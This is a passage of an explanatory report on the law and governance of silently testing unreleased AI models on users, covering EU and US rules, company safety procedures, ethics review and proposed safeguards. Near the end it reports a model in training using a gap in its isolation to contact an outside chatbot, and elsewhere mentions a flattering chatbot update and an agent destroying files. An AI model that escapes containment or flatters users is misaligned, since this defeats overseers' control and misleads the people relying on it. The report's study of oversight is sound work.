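The EU's reason for requiring consent applies equally well to chatbots. Consent is necessary "taking into account the possible consequences of such testing on individuals", according to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion can also have serious consequences. However, the legislators were creating a special path for products that must pass formal checks before sale, and a general chatbot doesn't have to pass those checks. Accordingly, the act's definition of real-world testing refers to tests that verify whether a system meets the act's requirements. A company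 that only wants to know which answers users prefer could argue that it isn't doing real-world testing.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this testing option to more products, but not to chatbots. Companies can now use it for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, and a new article lets member states allow similar tests for a further group of products (AI Act Explorer's *Article 60a*). The omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments did not change the definitions of informed consent or of placing a model on the market.

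### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. Chatbot users normally know this already. The rule does not require the company to name the model, so the company can replace one model with another without breaking it.

The rule would matter more for an app that passes itself off as a human adviser. If its developer switched to a stealth model, customers would still have a right to know that they were talking to a machine, but not that the model was an anonymous company's preview. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that companies can choose suitable ways to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

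Article 50 also requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The mark shows that an AI produced the content but need not identify the model. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* excludes source code from this requirement, so the mark would not help most users of coding models.

### Data protection and anonymous companies

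The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in a test whether or not the AI Act does. It distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A controller must identify itself to the people whose data it uses and tell them why it wants the data, who will receive it and whether it will send the data outside the EU. A controller that uses a processor needs a contract with it.

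While Ox Alpha's maker was anonymous, European businesses could not make such a contract with it. They also couldn't assess where the data would go, as The Next Web noted. A company that keeps people's prompts to evaluate or train its own model is using them for its own purposes, which normally makes it a controller. It then can't stay anonymous, because it has to identify itself to the people concerned, usually within a month if it got their data from someone else.

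OpenRouter could defend itself by pointing to the hashed identifiers that replace users' names. If the anonymous company has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data may not count as personal data in its hands. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this kind of reasoning in 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority. But the court also held that whoever collects the data must tell people about its recipients at the time of collection, even if the recipients can't identify them. The defence also fails when a prompt contains a name.

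A general privacy notice, including Arena's or OpenRouter's, may list categories of recipients, such as "AI developers", instead of naming each one. But in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a European user who formally requests access to their data is normally entitled to know the actual recipients. OpenRouter reserves the right to withhold an anonymous provider's "name or origin" at the provider's request. A contract can't remove the right of access, so a European user of a stealth model could probably insist on the provider's name.

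Withholding a model's origin causes a separate problem, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries without an EU decision that their data protection is adequate. China, where Z.ai is based, has no such decision. A company sending personal data there would normally need special contract terms and an assessment of Chinese law, and it can't arrange either if it doesn't know the data is going to China. These duties don't apply to someone who uses a stealth model purely for a private hobby, but they do apply to a freelance programmer who gives it a client's customer records.

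Silent routing within one company's product raises fewer GDPR questions, since the company already holds the data and users know its name. The company must still state its purposes clearly. Guidelines from European data protection authorities give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor practice, because people can't tell which services it means. A privacy policy with only that sentence would be a weak basis for using conversations to test a new model. A specific notice about model testing would be better, and wouldn't have to reveal which model answered a particular request.

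Business customers have a stronger position because an AI company often acts as their data processor, which means it may use personal data only on their documented instructions. If it also uses their prompts to decide whether its next model is ready, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose, and would need either a contract that permits this or to leave those customers out of the test.

### When silence breaks American consumer law

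Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The strongest case would involve a paid product whose menu shows one model while another answers. The menu is an express claim, and the FTC generally presumes that such claims matter to consumers. A clause about periodic updates in the terms would be a weak defence, since the FTC does not normally let fine print correct a misleading statement. The company might reply that customers received a better model than they chose. That could reduce the harm, but a programmer who chose a model because she had tested it on her own code would still have relied on the name shown.

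A product that tells users it chooses a model automatically is easier to defend. Its users don't expect a particular model, so using an unreleased one contradicts less of what the company told them. Arena and OpenRouter are safer still, because they disclose that the models are anonymous. Arena's larger risk is over data, because its *FAQ* firmly promises that nobody can link users to shared data, while its privacy policy gives it broader permissions. The promise could be deceptive if Arena ever used those permissions.

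Complete silence is harder to call deceptive. In 1984, the FTC ruled on the tractor maker International Harvester's failure to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spurt from the tank. Accidents were very rare but caused severe burns and at least one death. The FTC held that the silence was unfair, but that it was not deceptive because it contradicted no claim the company had made.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Users can't avoid a test they don't know about. The company could argue convincingly that testing on a few users can protect everyone else, but it would have to explain why it couldn't get the same benefit while notifying them. The FTC would probably have the most trouble proving substantial injury. Lost money or physical harm can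 qualify, as can small losses to many people, but the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness normally excludes purely emotional harm. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case against a company whose agent destroyed customers' files than against one whose chatbot flattered customers.

The FTC has never publicly settled how Section 5 applies to undisclosed experiments, and the 2014 complaint about Facebook produced no announced penalty. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The reported subjects do not include undisclosed tests, but documents about an incident could still show that customers were using an unreleased model.

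Users can't sue under Section 5 themselves. Most states have similar consumer laws, however, and many of those allow private lawsuits.

### The DETOUR Act

The DETOUR Act would have addressed undisclosed experiments directly. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, first introduced it in 2019. It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. It would have barred them from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent, and accepting a general service agreement would not have counted as consent.

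The bill would also have required the company to tell users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. An independent review board would have had to approve behavioural research in advance. The FTC would have enforced the rules.

ChatGPT is far above the user threshold, while Arena and most stealth providers would probably have fallen below it. Whether a test of two models counted as a behavioural experiment would have depended on what the company measured. Comparing how often people return after talking to each model studies their behaviour, but comparing how often each model's code passes automatic checks arguably doesn't, even though the company would still have divided its users into groups. A company could have avoided the consent rule for some tests by measuring only the models' output, but it would have lost the preference data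 it usually wants.

Critics could object that the bill required the same consent for testing a new button colour as for trying to change people's moods, if the company studied how users responded. People asked to consent to every minor test would soon learn to click "agree" without reading. Senators reintroduced versions of the bill in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law.

### System cards and "experimental" models

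Leading developers normally publish a system card only when they release a model, and companies and their critics have disagreed about when a test becomes a release.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the best-known dispute. On 25 March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version to developers and paying subscribers, and within days opened it to free users. It did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after launch. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it was using the experimental release to gather feedback, had already tested the model's safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

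In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had accepted at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

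Google's reply had some support in the Seoul commitments, which require public transparency but set no deadline for a model card and let companies withhold some sensitive information. Its position was weaker under its 2023 White House commitments, which included a promise to publish reports on all significant new public releases. Anyone with a free account could use Gemini 2.5 Pro by the end of March 2025, regardless of what Google called the release. An unpublished safety check also doesn't help users decide whether to try the model.

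National Law Review lists the transparency report among the duties already in effect under SB 53, and the statute has no exception for models that a company labels experimental, preview or beta. If Google released a similar frontier model to the general public today, it would probably have to publish the report by the day of release. Google could argue that it released the model primarily to get feedback, but people with ordinary accounts would be using it for their own work.

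Under SB 53, a company may have a stronger duty to publish safety information when it announces a preview than when it silently tests the same model on a small share of its traffic, because in the silent test it has not offered the model to anyone as a product. In 2025, for example, Google told people that they were using an experimental model.

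## Who reviews these tests, and what other arrangements have been proposed?

The law rarely requires an outsider to approve a test on an AI company's users, so the company normally decides whether to run one. Leading developers have published procedures for deciding when a model is safe enough to use, but these mainly cover full launches and catastrophic risks.

### What the companies' procedures require

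A recent example is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated computer systems, use by its employees on real work, and supply to outside people and organisations. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

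Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to bypass security limits and how it behaves when past coding work is replayed. Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more evaluations, publishes the results in a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes part of this sequence. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within what people have authorised, before OpenAI's staff could use it. Its use was then restricted for a period before more employees got it as a coding agent.

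A silent A/B test falls between the second and third stages. The people in it are outsiders, so the checks for outside use ought to apply, but the third stage is about supplying a model widely. OpenAI also published Astra's system card on the day of release, and by then a preference test would normally be over. The clearest published rule on A/B tests is still in OpenAI's May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, which puts them after the safety checks. OpenAI did not specify there who approves a test, how many users it may include or what result would end it.

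Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The framework deals with the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks, so a model that flatters people could easily pass. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was being rewritten in August 2026, so these details may have changed.

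Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what such policies share, including set times for evaluations and some internal and external oversight. A company could fully comply with such a policy and still test an unreleased model on people without telling them, either in its own product or under a code name on Arena, provided the model was not catastrophically dangerous.

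Governments sometimes step in before a launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and grant access customer by customer. The administration was concerned about security, and its request did not address users' consent.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a procedure that looked stricter. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft says reviews powerful models "in advance of their first release". In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of its Bing chatbot on users in India.

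Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first reveal the test or what it had learned. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the test to November 2022 and reported that users had complained about the chatbot at the time. The public heard of those complaints only in February 2023, after the chatbot had told a journalist it loved him.

Microsoft changed its account of its chatbot tests in India. In February 2023 it told the technology site The Verge that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models there since late 2020. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that small trials had included answers from an early version of GPT-4, and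 that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

*The New Yorker* added in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The magazine based this on its interviews and documents, whereas Microsoft itself conceded that the review was missing.

Microsoft also states that the board did review GPT-4, so the review seems to have come after some people in India had used the model. A rule about "first release" leaves room for this, because a company can decide that a small trial isn't a release. A rule that applied before any outside user tried a model would be harder to misread. But the board had little power under either wording, because one partner could bypass it. The board may still have existed in October 2025, when OpenAI listed a "DSB" among its internal oversight bodies.

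The complaints from India might have been useful if someone with the power to delay the launch had read them. It isn't public whether anyone did. The people who complained had borne the risk of an early model, and Microsoft then launched the chatbot with the same kind of faults.

### Studies that do go to an ethics board

AI companies do use ethics review for some research. In March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally. For one, the MIT team ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, the same trial that linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

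An IRB approved the trial in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. The paper does not explain how they recruited participants or what they told them beforehand, but participants must have known they were in a study because they had to report on their own feelings.

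For the other study, OpenAI's software analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and the company surveyed some users. No person read the conversations, and the software kept only labels, such as whether a user had expressed affection. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab mention IRB approval only for the trial. Both studies left out users who reported being under 18.

About a month later, OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update after its own A/B test. Both experiments varied how engaging a chatbot was, but the trial measured whether people were lonelier afterwards, while the A/B test measured whether they liked the answers and came back. The trial's volunteers had better protection and were probably also at less risk, because they knew what they had joined and the researchers were looking for harm.

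Other companies divide their work in a similar way. Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which its researchers name in their papers. It approved, for example, a study by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in *Science* (2024), in which a language model helped groups of British volunteers find common ground on political questions. Facebook announced an internal review process in October 2014, after the scandal over its news feed experiment. Studies of particular groups (such as people of a certain age), studies of deeply personal matters (such as emotions) and work with academics would get an extra check before they began.

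Facebook's criteria suit chatbots better than a rule based on whether the company intends to publish, because they depend partly on what is being studied. A trial of a warmer or more agreeable personality is in effect a study of emotions. But Facebook's own employees did the reviewing, and outsiders could not see which projects they rejected.

In 2026, Anthropic tried a different arrangement, letting outside researchers study stored conversations. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped totals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the safeguards. Anthropic dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts, and its legal and privacy staff checked each study's questions. Specialists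 at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

Anthropic (2026) describes legal and privacy reviews in its post about the pilot but mentions no ethics board, though the universities may have had their own. Under its contracts, the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, which could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy.

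In the pilot, the Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half the conversations. The exact share is uncertain because Claude sorted the conversations, and Anthropic warns that Claude's categories are interpretations. But even if the true share were a quarter, a company that tested a model on a random sample of conversations without telling users would be testing it on many consequential tasks.

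METR's sample also spanned the release of a new Claude model, so its researchers could compare how people worked before and after. This comparison doesn't require secretly assigning users to models, because the release is public. It is weaker than an A/B test because users and their tasks also change over time, and its results come too late to inform the decision whether to release the model.

In most of these examples, whether a test gets ethics review depends on who the researchers are and whether they want to publish. Universities and journals require review, while a product team needs only the company's permission. The risk to users matters less than one would expect, and testing a new model personality on users without telling them can get less review than surveying them about it.

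### Review boards for companies

In 2013, the year before the Facebook scandal, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* that companies that study their customers each set up a small review committee. Its members would come from several fields and check projects in advance against principles like those of the Belmont Report. Review would not depend on federal funding or plans to publish, so the committee could cover an A/B test that a university's board would never see.

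Companies would object to the delay, but development could continue during a review because the board could read the plan while staff were still running their own checks. If development stopped for each review, two-week reviews of the five major updates OpenAI shipped to GPT-4o in a year would take ten weeks in total. Most tests would not need a separate review if the board approved standing conditions, such as limits on the number of users and the length of the test and a list of harms to measure. The board would then review only tests that did not meet those conditions.

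A harder objection is that existing boards have a mixed record. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. A company that can choose its board may look for a lenient one. Cornell's board declined to review the Facebook experiment, and Zurich's committee gave the Reddit researchers advice they could ignore. These failures are a stronger reason to give a board binding powers and make it publish its decisions than to have no board, since the Zurich committee did identify several of the problems in advance.

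Keeping reviewers independent would also be difficult. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

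A board for user tests could do its job with much less access. It would need the test plan, the number of people involved, the results of earlier safety checks and a final report. It would also need a way to learn of tests that nobody had submitted. The most practical way may be a log of every model that answers the public, which the company must keep anyway to run its service.

### Asking for volunteers

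A company could also invite users to join a permanent pool of testers, as software companies have done for years. Microsoft's Windows Insider programme, for instance, lets people choose how unfinished a version of Windows they run.

In May 2025, after withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would give direct feedback before a launch. It promised this only "in some cases", so it could skip the phase for a given launch without breaking its promise. It is not clear from public evidence how often OpenAI has used such a phase. If Codex did send subscribers' requests to GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, the subscribers who discovered this on their usage pages had evidently not volunteered for that test, though OpenAI could have been running an alpha phase alongside it.

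The usual argument against volunteers is that they differ from everyone else. Statisticians can partly correct for this by reweighting. They work out the result separately for each kind of user and then combine the results in the proportions found among all users:

overall preference = Σ (share of all users in group *g*) × (preference in group *g*).

Suppose programmers make up 60% of the volunteers but only 20% of all users, and 60% of programmers prefer the new model, compared with 45% of everyone else. Then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54% of the volunteers prefer the new model. Reweighting to match all users gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%, so most users would probably prefer the old one.

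Reweighting can correct only for differences the company has measured. Volunteers may be more patient with mistakes than other people in the same profession, for example, and weighting by profession would not correct for that. The company could check by comparing how volunteers and other users rate the current model. If the two groups rate it similarly, they are more likely to rate the new model similarly too.

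Finding enough volunteers would be a problem mainly for small companies, which might have to wait longer for their results or accept less precise ones.

### Labels

A visible label beside the answer, such as "pre-release model", would warn users when they need it. It would matter most for agents, because a programmer who saw the label could withdraw permission to run commands before the model did anything.

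A programmer who keeps important work away from a model labelled as unreleased is reacting sensibly, though companies may object that the label changes how people behave. For a preference test, the company could instead give everyone a general notice and reveal the model's name once the user has rated the answer, as Arena does with released models.

Companies could also measure how much such a notice changes behaviour. They could show it to a group of users, give a small share of that group the new model and leave the rest with the old one. The notice would be true for everyone who saw it. Comparing those who kept the old model with users who saw no notice would isolate the notice's effect. If the effect were small, companies would have little reason to keep the tests secret.

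Users might start to ignore a label that appears on every answer, as they do with cookie banners. Companies could avoid this by labeling only new models and large changes, and announcing routine updates in release notes. In May 2025, OpenAI made a similar commitment for launches, but not for tests, promising to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Keeping some people and conversations out

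Product teams could exclude minors, as the MIT trial did, at least where the company already estimates users' ages. People in crisis are harder to exclude in advance, because the crisis may begin during the test. As soon as signs of a crisis appear, the company could move the conversation to the released model that handles crises best.

Software that looks for such signs makes mistakes, but wrongly excluding someone from a test does little harm. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a filter detected 90% of them, about 150 would stay in the test. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, the company would lose about 50,000 testers per million users, and those people would keep the model they already had. A filter that blocked users from the service could not be allowed to flag so many people by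 mistake.

A stronger objection is that the company would then release a model to vulnerable people without having tested it with any of them. But the company can study much of the risk to them without exposing them to the model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult examples from real use, with separate tests for users under 18, and reported that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI also tested Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' coding work and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol.

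"Deployment simulation" has since become one of the methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). But the recorded user in a replayed conversation cannot react to what the new model writes, so a delusion that grows over weeks of conversation would be hard to reproduce this way. To observe one, a company would need either consenting participants under clinical supervision or close monitoring after release.

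### Rules for stopping a test

Researchers who run drug trials often decide in advance what results would make them stop, and a committee separate from the research team watches the data. A company testing an unreleased model could similarly decide to end the test if a set number of users show signs of serious harm.

The limit has to allow for chance. Among 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week even without a test. If the company stopped each test at eight cases, it would end many harmless tests. The table uses limits that a harmless model would reach only about 1% of the time, and gives the chance that each limit would detect a model that doubled the rate. It assumes that the company checks once, after a week, and that its software recognises every case.

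| People given the new model | Expected cases in a week | Stop at | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | 54% |
| 30,000 | 21 | 33 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 91 | over 99.9% |

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. With four weekly checks, a harmless model would have roughly a 4% chance of reaching the limit at some point. That risk of having to pause and look more closely seems acceptable, though companies may object that false alarms delay good models.

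In a small test of 10,000 people, the rule misses a doubled rate almost half the time, so the company would have to rely more on reading individual conversations. It would also need someone to act on the findings, and OpenAI's internal incidents suggest this can be slow. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

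OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Consumer services are more complicated, and restoring the earlier GPT-4o took about a day. In September, the decision apparently took the most time, so a limit agreed in advance could save more time than a faster shutoff. The limit would work best if the person applying it were not also responsible for the launch date.

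Close monitoring costs money because it takes extra computing. In August 2026, Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring required about 20% more computing. If a company monitored only a test on 1% of its traffic, and each request used about the same amount of computing, the whole service would need about 0.2% more.

### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing would suit secret tests best, because it doesn't affect behaviour during the test. A company could message each participant with the dates, the kind of tasks involved and any fault it had found, and offer to delete the conversations. For example, someone who had asked the flattering GPT-4o update about stopping a medicine would learn that the answer should be checked.

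The message to users need not name the model, since a company might not want to reveal one it had decided not to release. The company could write, "Between 3 and 10 March, some of your answers came from a version that agreed with users too readily," which would reveal very little to a rival. If the model was going to be released, the company could wait until the announcement to send the message, though it should tell users immediately about a dangerous fault.

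People might also ignore an important message if they received many about trivial tests. Companies could list most tests in the account settings and send messages only about those that found a fault. The technology exists, since the usage pages in Codex already listed calls by model. But debriefing can't give anyone the chance to refuse, so it works better as an addition to a general notice than as a replacement for one.

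### Requirements for publication

Conferences and journals can refuse work that lacks proper review. Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has asked researchers to complete a checklist with their papers. For studies with human subjects, they must state whether they described the risks to participants and whether an IRB or an equivalent body approved the work. Answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection, but reviewers can ask about it.

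Such a requirement could change habits in a field where few papers using crowdworkers mention a review board. Researchers would have to think about review before collecting data, because they could not get approval afterwards. Reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as a human subject, or people who study votes on chatbot answers could mark the question as not applicable.

Companies might then publish less, as they may have done after the Facebook scandal. A lighter rule might avoid this. Conferences could accept papers on user experiments that no board had approved if the researchers explained what the participants knew, what harms the company measured and who could have stopped the test. Readers would learn something about how these tests work, but the rule would not cover a test run to choose a product, like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update.
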